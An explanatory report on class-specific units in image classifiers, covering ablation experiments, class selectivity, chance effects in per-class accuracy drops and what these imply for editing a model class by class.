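# Class-specific neurons in image classifiers and their use in model editing

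## Units, ablation and the case for editing by class

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list of classes, such as "truck", "frog" or "ski resort". It computes the label using thousands of small computing elements called units or neurons. Some units seem to matter a good deal to one class and hardly at all to the others, and researchers call these class-specific. If a class really does have its own units, an engineer could delete the class, correct mistakes about it or update it by changing only those units. This would be a form of model editing, which means changing a small part of a trained network to alter one behaviour while leaving its other behaviour unchanged.

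### From a picture to a label

A convolutional network processes an image with filters, which are small grids of learned weights, often three by three. The network slides each filter across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath, adds up the products plus a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The resulting map, called a channel, shows how strongly the filter's pattern appears at each place. The numbers in it are the channel's activations. Each filter in the next layer takes all of this layer's channels as input, so later layers can respond to more complex patterns.

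In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied VGG-16, a common image classifier with 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Its last convolutional layer has 512 channels, each a 14 by 14 grid of activations. Each neuron in a fully connected layer takes in every output of the previous layer and produces a single number rather than a grid. In this report, "unit" and "neuron" both mean a whole channel in a convolutional layer or one hidden neuron in a fully connected layer. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) used "unit" in the same way in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*.

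The final layer produces one score, called a logit, for each class. To compute it, the network multiplies the output of every unit in the last hidden layer by a learned weight for that class, sums the products and adds a bias. The class with the highest logit is the prediction. Many networks then convert the logits into probabilities, but this doesn't change the prediction.

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, measure how close a prediction is to changing with the correct-class margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the incorrect ones. For example, a photograph of a bedroom might get a logit of 7.1 for "bedroom" and 6.8 for "youth hostel", a margin of 0.3. If one unit contributes 0.5 to the first logit and 0.1 to the second, removing it lowers them to 6.6 and 6.7, and the label changes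 to "youth hostel". On a photograph with a margin of 3, the same removal would shrink the margin but leave the label, and therefore the accuracy, unchanged.

### Units in a vision transformer

Since 2020 many classifiers have used transformers. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut the image into square patches and turned each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. They added one more vector, the classification token, whose final state feeds the layer that computes the logits. Each transformer layer has an attention block, which moves information between patches, and an MLP (or feed-forward) block, which processes each vector separately. Both blocks add their output to their input instead of replacing it, so every vector is a running sum of the earlier blocks' outputs. This sum is called the residual stream.

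In a vision transformer, the closest counterpart of a channel is a unit in the MLP block. In ViT-Base, the block's first linear layer expands each vector from 768 numbers to 3,072, and the second shrinks it back to 768. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines a neuron as one output of that first layer, and the same definition applies here. With 12 layers, ViT-Base has 36,864 such units. Like a channel, each unit performs the same computation at every position. A 224-by-224-pixel image gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the same number of positions as VGG-16's 14-by-14 grid, and the classification token adds one more.

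The total changes with the definition of a unit. Shah and colleagues treat every row of the weight matrices in the 12 transformer layers, including attention, as a component, and count 82,944 in a model of the same size. In ResNet-50, a convolutional network, they count 22,720 filters. The percentage of a network's units that matters to a class therefore means little unless the reader knows which units the researchers counted.

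### Three datasets

Most of the experiments use one of three collections of labelled images. CIFAR-10, the smallest, has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in 10 non-overlapping classes, with exactly 1,000 test images per class (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). The most widely used ImageNet subset has 1,000 object classes, with 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images, or 50 per class. Places365 contains scenes, such as bedrooms and waterfalls, in 365 categories. *Places* (2016) reports 1,803,460 training images in total and 50 validation images per class, although Bau and colleagues describe a validation set of 100 per class.

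The number of test images per class limits what an experiment can detect. ImageNet has 50 per class, so a ten-point fall in one class's accuracy means five more misclassified images. On CIFAR-10, the same fall means 100 more. The number of classes also matters, because losing one class completely lowers overall accuracy by up to 10 points on CIFAR-10 but by at most 0.1 on ImageNet.

### Ablation

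The main way to find out what a unit does is to disable it. Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, trace the idea to neuroscience, where researchers study a brain region by observing what an animal or person can no longer do after that region is damaged. In an artificial network, the experimenter can control the damage exactly and undo it.

An ablation experiment starts with a trained network and a set of images it was not trained on. The researcher measures the network's accuracy on these images, then fixes one unit's output at a constant, usually zero, at every position and for every image. The researcher leaves the rest of the network unchanged and measures its accuracy on the same images again. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, report the overall accuracy drop, measured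 over all the test images, and a class accuracy drop for each class, measured only on images of that class.

In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a network with 20 units in its first hidden layer to recognise handwritten digits. It reached 94.6% accuracy. Disabling one of the 20 units lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while disabling another lowered it by 1.4.

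A unit can contribute to classification even if removing it causes only a small drop in accuracy, because another unit may do the same work. When Meyes and colleagues disabled pairs of units, accuracy fell by more than the sum of the drops from disabling each unit alone, as expected if units partly back each other up. Many studies therefore ablate groups of units. Morcos and colleagues removed units cumulatively in random order, while Zhou and colleagues also tried a greedy procedure that, at each step, adds to the ablated group the unit whose removal most reduces accuracy on a chosen class.

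Researchers also switch units off in different ways. Morcos and colleagues fix the unit's activation directly, as do Bau and colleagues, while Zhou and colleagues set its weights and bias to zero. The two methods often have the same effect, but a unit with zero weights and a nonzero bias can still output a constant. Meyes and colleagues trained their digit network without biases, so zeroing the incoming weights was enough. Batch normalisation, a step in many convolutional networks that rescales each channel and adds a learned shift, can likewise turn a zeroed filter's output into another constant.

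None of these procedures includes retraining, which can hide the effect of ablation. When Meyes and colleagues retrained a damaged VGG-19, a larger relative of VGG-16, in a separate experiment, most of the lost accuracy came back after a single round, even with up to 80% of the filters in one layer removed. Ablation without retraining measures what the existing network relies on, not what a network would need in order to learn the task.

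#### Zero or the mean

Setting an ablated unit to zero is a convention, and other values can give different results. The most common alternative is the unit's mean activation over many images. Morcos and colleagues found that clamping units to their means did significantly more damage than clamping them to zero in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, and they used zero from then on.

Setting a unit to zero can disturb other classes less than setting it to its mean, even though the mean looks more neutral. This is probably because a ReLU unit outputs zero when its feature is absent, so later layers have received that value constantly in training. Consider a unit in the last hidden layer that responds to only one class. Clamping it to zero changes nothing on images where its output was already zero, while clamping it to its mean adds a little evidence for its class to all of those images.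 However, the mean leaves the class's average logit unchanged, whereas zero lowers it. The choice of value therefore affects how damage to one class compares with damage to the rest, which is the comparison that matters for class-specific units.

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two effects of replacing a component's output. The replacement deletes information about the input, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure. It can also "spoof" later layers, either by making the input look like a different one or by producing a combination of signals that never occurred in training. To separate the two effects, they search for the constant that does the least damage and attribute any damage beyond that to spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2-small, a language model, using a task of completing a sentence with the right name. For the median component,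 the best constant caused 11.1% of the loss that zero caused and 33.0% of the loss that the mean caused. Zero therefore did more damage than the mean, the reverse of what Morcos and colleagues saw.

The architecture probably accounts for much of this difference. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that the components of a transformer all write to the shared residual stream, so zeroing even an irrelevant one can push later components outside their normal range. Li and Janson also ablated whole attention heads and MLP blocks, whose outputs do not rest at zero as a ReLU channel's do. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which also studies language models, treats zero as an arbitrary value and repeats its main experiments with the mean as a check. The same precaution makes sense for vision transformers. Shah and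 colleagues, who use zero, caution that ablations in general systematically shift the network's activations rather than remove a component from the computation.

#### A unit is not a weight

Some studies use "neuron" to mean a single weight rather than a whole unit. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, rank individual weights and call each one a "weight-level neuron". Setting a weight to zero cuts one connection, which they state is not the same as deactivating a unit. A unit can have thousands of weights; a three-by-three filter with 512 input channels, for example, has 4,608. Chen and colleagues found that the largest 10% of weights overlapped by at most about 25% with the weights whose removal hurt accuracy most. This is a reason not to judge a weight's importance by its size, but it doesn't show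 whether whole units specialise in classes.

### The argument for editing by class

Kim and Do (2025) describe practical reasons for edits of this kind in *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing*. The owner of a classifier that detects disease in medical images or faults in manufacturing may need it to forget a class or adapt to new conditions. Kim and Do say existing methods either do little beyond correcting errors or need extensive retraining.

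Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *NeuSemSlice*, make the case for editing by class with an analogy to slicing, a technique programmers use to isolate the lines of code that affect a given result and change them without side effects. Neural networks do not come in separate modules, but NeuSemSlice scores units separately for each class and treats the highest scorers as critical. An engineer can then keep only the critical units to shrink the model, retrain only them to fix errors, or freeze them while the other units learn something new. Shah and colleagues disable random groups of components many times and fit a linear model that predicts how each component affects a given prediction. They use the result to choose which components to ablate, for example to correct individual errors or make the model forget a class.

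Behind proposals like these lies an argument with five premises, which their proponents seldom set out together.

1. *Removing certain units damages mainly one class.* Zhou, Sun and colleagues gave an early version when they reported that ablating one unit hardly affects overall accuracy but can badly hurt particular classes. Their claim was about a subset of classes. An editor who wants to touch one class needs the damage to be narrower than that.

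2. *A measurement can find those units.* Trying every possible group is out of the question, so an editor needs a score that points to the right ones. Candidates include the effect of ablating each unit alone, its average activation on the class and scores based on gradients. Another is class selectivity, which compares a unit's response to its favourite class with its response to the others, and which Morcos and colleagues found to be a poor guide to importance.

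3. *The set belongs to that class and is stable.* "The units for ski resorts" should not turn out to be the units for mountains as well, and they should not change with the sample of images or the scoring method. Wang and colleagues report that images of one category share influential neurons in vision transformers, and also that categories with similar meanings have similar ones.

4. *Changing the set changes what the network can do with the class, not only what it outputs.* Anyone can stop a classifier from answering "ski resort" by blocking that logit. The earlier layers would still distinguish ski resorts from everything else. This premise carries most weight in class unlearning, where the aim is a network that behaves as if it had never trained on the class.

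5. *Editing the set works better than an edit made without localisation*, that is, without first finding which units carry the class. The fair comparison is with methods that have the same data and computing time, such as retraining all the weights briefly or changing an equal number of random units. Kim and Do's own method is another kind of rival, since it shifts the network's internal representation of a class along a direction instead of selecting units.

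Different uses depend on different premises. Someone correcting a handful of wrong labels only needs the output to change and can do without the fourth premise, but someone deleting a class for legal or privacy reasons needs it. The third matters most to an engineer who plans to maintain a classifier part by part over several rounds of updates, since a list of units made before the first update has to remain valid after it. The fifth matters for every use, because even an accurate map of a class's units is of little practical use if ordinary fine-tuning gives the same result with less work.

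## Importance to one class and importance to the whole task

A unit can matter a great deal to one class and still leave almost no trace in overall accuracy. Suppose a test set has *C* classes with the same number of images in each. Write *d*₁ for the fall in accuracy on class 1 after an ablation, *d*₂ for the fall on class 2, and so on up to class *C*, with a negative number for any class that improves. This list is the vector of class accuracy drops. The overall accuracy drop, *D*, is its mean:

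*D* = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*_C) / *C*

The formula holds because every class has the same number of test images. If the classes differ in size, each drop is weighted by the number of images in its class, so a rare class has even less influence on the total.

Zhou and colleagues summarise the vector by its largest entry, the max class accuracy drop. This gives each unit one number, which makes units easy to rank, but it doesn't show how many other classes also lost accuracy. Meyes and colleagues found that some units in their digit network mattered to most classes, some only to particular ones, and some to none.

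### The bed unit

Zhou and colleagues trained the convolutional networks AlexNet and ResNet18 on ImageNet and on Places. They ablated one unit at a time and measured accuracy on validation images, using 200 per class for Places.

The main example is a unit in conv5, the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places. The images that activate it most show beds. Ablating the unit lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on "youth hostel" fell by 23 points and accuracy on "bedroom" by 15.

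Losing 23 points in one of 365 classes lowers the mean accuracy by only 0.06 points, and the 15 points lost for "bedroom" lower it by another 0.04. The overall drop of 0.2 points equals about 73 class-points, where one class-point is one point of accuracy lost in one class. Because the published accuracies are rounded, the true total could be anywhere from about 37 to 110. If the 73 class-points were spread evenly across all classes, each would lose 0.2 points, less than one image in 200.

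By the same sum, "youth hostel" accounts for about a third of the net loss (between a fifth and three-fifths, allowing for rounding), and the rest comes from other classes. The unit looks specific to beds, which several classes depend on. Ablating it to delete "youth hostel" would also damage "bedroom" and probably other scenes with beds.

Other units follow this pattern. Ablating one that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points and also reduced it on "fountain" and "hot spring". In the network trained on ImageNet, a unit that responds to trade signs on a white background mattered most to "ambulance", "tow truck" and "pop bottle". More than half of the conv5 units in the Places network lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points when ablated, although no single unit lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point.

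A few classes gained slightly from each ablation. Zhou and colleagues saw no connection in meaning between these classes and the ablated unit. These gains could be real, because removing evidence for one class can correct images that the network had wrongly assigned to it. Because gains cancel part of the losses, the overall drop in accuracy understates the damage. A class can even gain when the neurons identified as specific to it are ablated. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that this raised accuracy on "country" and "pop" in an audio model that classifies music by genre, while ablating random neurons had no effect.

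Some recent work still measures only overall accuracy. Chen and colleagues, for example, found that about a third of the largest 10% of weights had minimal impact on it when perturbed. Because overall accuracy averages over all classes, some of those weights could still matter to a single class, especially on datasets with many classes.

### Groups of units, random directions and training methods

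Zhou and colleagues also used their greedy procedure on conv5 to build a separate group of units for each class. Removing five units chosen this way lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. In the classes they plotted individually, accuracy was very low after they removed 10 to 15 units. Removing the same number of random units made a negligible difference.

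Another control tests whether individual units are special. At each position in the image, a layer with 256 units produces 256 numbers, which define a point in a space with one axis per unit. Zhou and colleagues rotated these axes at random, so that each new axis mixed many units, then set one of the new coordinates to zero and rotated back. Without the zeroing step, the two rotations cancel and the network behaves as before.

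In both AlexNet and ResNet18, deleting a unit reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more than deleting a random direction did, which would not happen if information about a class were spread evenly over all directions. Deleting a unit also reduced overall accuracy more, but the difference was tiny.

How strongly a class depends on single units also varies with training. Zhou and colleagues trained one version of AlexNet with dropout on the conv5 channels, switching off a random half of them in each training batch so that the network couldn't rely on any one channel. Ablating single conv5 units in this network caused much smaller max class accuracy drops, although the drops in the preceding layer, conv4, grew. The network was also 2% less accurate. A unit's importance to a class therefore may not carry over to another network with the same architecture.

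Adding batch normalisation to all five convolutional layers also reduced the max class accuracy drops, with about the same overall accuracy. This comparison is harder to interpret because a zeroed filter followed by batch normalisation can still output a constant. Part of the difference might therefore come from how the filters were ablated.

### How large a drop chance can produce

The max class accuracy drop is sensitive to noise because each class accuracy is estimated from a limited number of images. With several hundred classes, the largest drop tends to be in a class where noise exaggerated the drop, even if the ablation has no particular effect on that class.

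Suppose an ablation changes 2% of all images from right to wrong and another 2% from wrong to right, regardless of class, so the true drop in accuracy is zero for every class. In a class with 50 test images, one image changes in each direction on average, but the net change varies between classes with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.04), or about 1.4 images, which is 2.8 percentage points. Among 1,000 such classes, the largest drop from chance alone will average about 9 points by a normal approximation, or about 10 if the calculation uses whole numbers of images.

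The same calculation gives the following values for other test sets:

| Images per class | Number of classes | Standard deviation of one class's drop | Expected largest drop by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 2.8 points | 9 to 10 points |
| 50 | 365 | 2.8 points | 8 to 9 points |
| 100 | 365 | 2.0 points | about 6 points |
| 200 | 365 | 1.4 points | about 4 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.6 points | about 1 point |

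The top row matches ImageNet and the bottom row CIFAR-10. The three middle rows cover the sizes reported for the Places365 validation set, including the 200 images per class that Zhou and colleagues used. The 2% rate is an assumption. The chance drop grows with the square root of the rate, so an ablation that changed four times as many predictions would double the drop.

The bed and waterfall results easily pass this test. With 200 images per class, a 23-point drop is a net loss of 46 images and a 50-point drop is a net loss of 100. Conv5 has 256 units, which gives 93,440 combinations of a unit and a class, and under the same assumptions the largest chance drop among them would be only 6 or 7 points. Chance would also not explain why the classes damaged are "waterfall", "fountain" and "hot spring" when the unit responds to waterfalls.

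Zhou and colleagues provide further evidence that the class hurt most by ablating a unit is rarely due to chance. They trained five copies of AlexNet from different random starting weights, then fitted a simple classifier on units from three of the copies. The classifier used measurements such as how strongly a unit responds to each class to predict which class its ablation would hurt most. It was right for 38% to 39% of units in the other two copies, compared with 0.3% for random guessing among the 365 classes.

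The finding that over half of the conv5 units, when ablated, lower some class's accuracy by more than 10 points is probably sound too, but it depends more on details such as the number of images per class. With 200 images per class, chance alone would typically produce a 10-point drop in the worst-hit class only if the ablation turned about 11% of all images from right to wrong and another 11% from wrong to right. That seems a lot for one unit out of 256. With 50 images per class, about 3% each way would be enough. As a rough check, chance alone would produce gains as large as the losses, but the gains that Zhou and colleagues saw were slight, so chance probably explains little of the larger drops.

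The comparisons with random directions and with dropout are more reliable than the raw numbers, because both sides of each comparison use the maximum over the same classes and images. Chance therefore raises both curves, and it would raise one more than the other only if one kind of ablation changed many more predictions overall.

The results for groups of units are the most vulnerable to chance effects. Zhou and colleagues describe no separate set of images for choosing the units, so the greedy search could favour units that happened to hurt those particular 200 images. Under the table's assumptions, and if the effects of separate units added up, ablating the five most damaging of 256 units would lower a class's accuracy by about 17 points even if none had any real link to the class. This estimate is pessimistic because many different ablations would probably change the classification of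 the same few borderline images. Still, the reported drop of 28 points is likely too high, and the random sets don't correct for this because they weren't chosen for their effect. The fall to very low accuracy after ablating 10 to 15 units is harder to attribute to chance.

### Choosing on some images and measuring on others

Statisticians call this problem circular analysis, or double dipping. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes it as using the same data to select what to analyse and then to test it, so noise in the data inflates the effect. The most direct remedy is to select on one part of the data and test on another.

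For ablation, an experimenter can split each class's validation images into two halves. They use the first half to find the class that ablating each unit damages most, or the units whose ablation most damages a given class. They then measure the drop on the second half, swap the halves and average the two results. In the made-up example above, this drop would be zero on average. Splitting leaves only 25 ImageNet images per class for each measurement, so individual results are noisier, but they are no longer biased towards large effects. Ranking the units on training images instead leaves the whole validation set for the test.

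Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) took this precaution in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*. They trained an AlexNet on unlabeled ImageNet pictures, then added a layer to classify pictures into the 1,000 classes. Using a separate collection of pictures, they found groups of units that responded selectively to faces, bodies, scenes or written words. They then zeroed every unit in one group, across the network, and looked for the ten classes whose recognition worsened most.

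When Prince and colleagues removed the face units, the ten worst-hit classes lost 53.2 points of top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right label is among the five highest-scoring ones. They measured this loss on different images from those used to pick the ten classes. When they removed the scene units instead, accuracy on the same ten classes rose by 2.4 points. Removing random groups of units of the same size produced no meaningful differences between classes.

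This is strong evidence that ablation can hurt some classes and spare others even when selection bias plays no part. But the damage was broad. ImageNet has no class for faces, and the classes that suffered most included several dog breeds as well as "seat belt" and "cradle", whose pictures often contain people. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reports a similar separation between broad categories in a newer model. Its ablations suppressed the 10% of units in the model's vision part that were most selective for a given category, and face recognition depended on the face units but not on those for other categories.

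### Telling real class effects from noise

The same difficulty arises on a larger scale in studies of pruning, which removes weights to make a network smaller. To deal with it, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 separate networks at each level of pruning. They removed weights gradually during training, so the networks could adapt, unlike a network after a plain ablation. They then tested whether each class's accuracy had changed by more or less than overall accuracy.

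Removing half the weights of ResNet-50 lowered its mean ImageNet accuracy only from 76.68% to 75.87%, but accuracy on 170 of the 1,000 classes changed significantly relative to the average. Removing 90% of the weights lowered mean accuracy to 72.60% and raised the number of affected classes to 637. Some classes did better than average and others worse, but the typical loss was much larger than the typical gain.

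The significance threshold of 0.05 would produce about 50 false positives in 1,000 tests if pruning affected every class equally. The 68 classes counted after removing 30% of the weights are therefore weak evidence of uneven damage, but the counts of 170 and 637 are far too high to be due to chance.

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) measured the noise in DeiT-III, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, by splitting the 50 validation images of each class into halves and checking whether the classes that lost the most accuracy in one half also lost the most in the other. After pruning 90% of the weights and briefly retraining the network, the correlation between the halves was 0.70. After pruning 70%, it was only 0.49, so a ranking of classes by damage would be quite unreliable. At the 90% level, two pruning methods hurt largely the same classes, with a rank correlation of 0.81,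 which is further evidence that the larger differences between classes are real.

Zhang also retrained the network briefly without pruning it. Retraining alone changed class accuracies with a standard deviation of 5.3 points, and pruning 70% of the weights added a further 5.7 points. Many edits include a short round of retraining, so to attribute a five-point change in one class's accuracy to the edit, an engineer needs to compare the edited network with one that was retrained in the same way but not edited.

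### Class-by-class ablation across ImageNet

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, ablated channels in ResNet-50 for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They estimated how much each channel in a layer contributed to the highest logit on each of the 50,000 validation images. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds data from a few learned patterns at a time, to find sets of channels that tended to contribute together. For each class, they took the pattern that best matched its images and removed the channels with the largest weights in that pattern.

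For "black widow", removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two best-matching patterns, greatly reduced accuracy on the class and had little effect on accuracy elsewhere. Across many classes, this method needed fewer channels to destroy recognition than a version that used activations instead of contributions. Ablation became much more effective between the network's sixth and seventh blocks. It worked less well in the vision transformer ViT-Base, possibly because Melander and colleagues treated its patches like positions in a convolutional network.

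They used ImageNet's validation images both to find the patterns and to test the ablations, so some selection bias is possible. The bias is probably smaller than in a greedy search, because they chose channels by their contribution to the logits rather than by the accuracy lost when each one was removed.

The choice of comparison matters more for editing. Melander and colleagues compared each target class with a random other class, which is rarely similar to the target. ImageNet has five spider classes besides "black widow". If the ablation for "black widow" lowered accuracy on each of them by 50 points, mean accuracy over the 999 remaining classes would fall by only 0.25 points. To rule out this kind of damage, someone editing the model needs to know the accuracy drop for every class, or at least for the classes most similar to the target.

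## Whether responding to a class means mattering to it

Measuring how much ablating each unit lowers accuracy on each class means running all the test images through the network once per unit. Recording how strongly every unit responds to each class takes a single run. If the units that respond strongly to a class were reliably the ones it depends on, someone editing the model could skip most of the ablations.

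The bed unit responds to beds, and removing it makes the classifier worse at recognizing bedrooms. But a unit can respond to a class without mattering to it, because its response depends on the layers before it and the effect of removing it depends on how later layers use its output. A unit could respond only to trucks and still have no effect on any decision, either because later layers give its output almost no weight or because other units supply the same evidence.

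### The class selectivity index

The most widely used measure of response is class selectivity, which Morcos and colleagues adapted from neuroscience. They average a unit's activation over the test images of each class, and for a channel also over all positions. Write μ_max for the highest of these class averages and μ_rest for the unit's mean activation across all the other classes. Then:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

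Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so the index ranges from 0 for a unit with the same average activation on every class to 1 for a unit active for only one class. The table shows four made-up units in a network with ten classes.

| Unit | μ_max | μ_rest | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: responds mainly to trucks | 6 | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| B: averages 1 on the first class, 2 on the second, and so on up to 10 | 10 | 5 | 0.33 |
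| C: same as A, but with activations a hundredth as large | 0.06 | 0.005 | 0.85 |
| D: gives 60 for one truck picture in ten and 0 for the other trucks | 6 | 0.5 | 0.85 |

If unit B's activation varies little within each class, you can use it to tell which of the ten classes a picture belongs to, whereas you can use A's only to tell whether the picture shows a truck, yet B scores far lower. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and repeated their experiments with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's output reduces uncertainty about the class, so units like B score well.

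Units C and D show two further problems with the index. It is a ratio, so it doesn't depend on how large the activations are, and it uses averages, so a few extreme responses can produce a high score. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) looked for units like D in AlexNet. They recorded responses to the 721,536 ImageNet pictures that the network classified correctly. For each unit, they found the class and the activation threshold that best separated that class from the rest. Even the most selective units missed many pictures of their class, responded above the threshold to many pictures of other classes, or both. Gale and colleagues conclude that the selectivity index gives misleadingly high estimates and that the hidden layers contain no real object detectors. A poor detector can still matter to a class, though, because the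 network adds up evidence from many units.

### Average damage and damage to one class

Morcos and colleagues tested whether selectivity predicts the effect of ablation in three networks: a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 128 units, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST; an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10; and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They ablated one unit at a time and measured how much the test loss rose. The loss, which is the error that training minimises, can rise even when no predicted label changes.

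They compared each unit's selectivity with the effect of ablating it, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both measures put the units in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and 0 if there is no consistent relation. On MNIST the correlation was 0.095, so selectivity was almost useless as a guide to a unit's importance, and ablating many highly selective units had minimal impact. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. On ImageNet, ablating selective units did no more harm than ablating unselective ones.

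Most of the negative correlation on CIFAR-10 came from the early layers, and later layers showed no correlation. Early layers were also the most sensitive to ablation in all three networks, while selectivity increased with depth. Early units tend to respond to simple patterns such as edges, which many classes share, so removing one can plausibly do widespread damage even if it isn't selective for any class.

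Morcos and colleagues went further and suggested that highly selective units "may actually be harmful". They based this partly on their finding that batch normalisation, which usually improves networks, made units less selective and raised their mutual information with the class. The ablations give this idea little support. Removing a harmful unit should improve the network, but a negative correlation shows only that removing selective units did less damage than removing others.

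Zhou and colleagues similarly found that ablating more selective units in their AlexNet trained on Places tended to lower overall accuracy less. But it tended to cause a larger drop in accuracy for whichever class was most affected. (They print these correlations with the opposite sign, apparently because they count a drop as a negative change.) The correlation between a unit's activation and the predicted probability of a class was about as good a guide to this larger drop as selectivity was. How closely the unit's activation matched the location of a visual concept, such as a bed, in the image was a weaker guide.

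Both results can hold because overall accuracy is an average over classes. Suppose that, in a network with 100 classes, ablating one unit lowers accuracy by 30 points on a single class and leaves the others unchanged. Overall accuracy then falls by only 0.3 points. Ablating a different unit instead lowers accuracy by 2 points on every class, and so by 2 points overall. The first unit matters less by overall accuracy but far more by the largest drop in any class. If selective units tend to resemble the first and unselective units the second, ablating selective units will tend to do less damage overall but more damage to a single class. This effect is stronger when there are more classes.

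The finding about single classes is the relevant one for model editing, but high selectivity suggests only that some class will lose accuracy when the unit is removed, and that isn't always the class the unit responds to most strongly. Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which class would lose the most accuracy. It did far better than chance, but when it relied on selectivity it was still wrong for about three units in five. Some of those errors are probably near misses, such as predicting "bedroom" instead of "youth hostel".

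### Comparing units within a layer

Selectivity and sensitivity to ablation both change from layer to layer, which complicates the comparison. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, examined this in fully connected networks trained on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They ranked the units and removed more and more of them from the top or bottom of the ranking, rather than ablating single units. They averaged their results over 35 to 50 copies of each network.

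They ranked units by mutual information and by their own version of selectivity. To compute selectivity, they recorded whether each unit was active or inactive on each image, measured how far its pattern for each class differed from its pattern over all images, and used the largest difference as the unit's score.

When all the units of an MNIST network were ranked together by mutual information, removing the lowest-ranked units did more damage than removing random ones. This was because the low-scoring units were mostly in the first hidden layer, and the second layer depended on their general features to build more specific ones.

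Within a single layer of networks with ReLU units, however, removing highly selective units generally hurt accuracy more than removing random units, and removing less selective ones hurt it less. There were exceptions, such as the second layer of the FashionMNIST network, where removing the least selective units hurt accuracy more than removing random ones.

Amjad and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Morcos and colleagues to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. This is plausible for the MNIST network, where the correlation of 0.095 was calculated across two layers together. It can't fully explain the CIFAR-10 result, because Morcos and colleagues also calculated the correlation layer by layer and still found it negative in the early layers. Batch normalisation may account for some of the difference.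 Morcos and colleagues normally used it in their convolutional networks, and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak link between their scores and damage in networks that had it. The link was also weak in networks with sigmoid units, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1.

Redundancy also weakens the link between a unit's response to a class and the damage caused by removing it. In the fourth hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network, which has 500 units, Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of the highest-scoring units before the network stopped being able to classify. Keeping only 100 of those units was enough for full accuracy. Ablating any one of them would therefore show very little, even if that unit carried a lot of information about the classes.

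A unit can also matter to a class without responding to that class in particular. Amjad and colleagues give the example of two units that are each on or off, where the picture belongs to one class if exactly one of them is on and to another class otherwise. Each unit alone gives no information about the class, but together they determine it. Any score computed for each unit separately would miss both.

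### Training networks with more or less selectivity

Ablation can't show whether a network needed selective units in the first place, since training might have produced an equally good network without them. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, made selectivity part of what the network was trained to optimise:

loss = classification error − α × mean selectivity

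They averaged the selectivity index over the units in each layer and then over all layers except the output layer. Because training minimises the loss, a negative α pushes selectivity down and a positive α pushes it up. They trained 20 networks from different random starting points for each setting.

Reducing selectivity did little harm to accuracy and sometimes improved it. In ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, lowering mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the ordinary network, and it became worse only below about 0.10. In ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, cutting selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. In a network similar to VGG-16, a tenfold cut lowered it by about one point.

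Increasing selectivity was much more damaging. Even the smallest increase tested significantly lowered ResNet18's accuracy, and the largest reduced it to about 25%.

A network could in principle satisfy the new loss and still be selective by spreading its signal for trucks, for example, over many units instead of one, so that a weighted sum of them responded to trucks alone. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching each layer for the weighted sums with the highest selectivity. In general, the maximum they found fell as they penalised selectivity more strongly, so the networks had not merely spread it across units. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed. Near the output, then, it may be possible to suppress class-selective units without removing class-selective combinations of units. Someone editing such a network would have to change combinations,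 because there would be few selective units.

The experiment shows that networks can classify well without many selective units, but an ordinary network may still use the ones it has, and those are the units that model editing works with. The accuracies also cover all classes together, so they don't show whether accuracy fell for particular classes.

#### Selective units early in training

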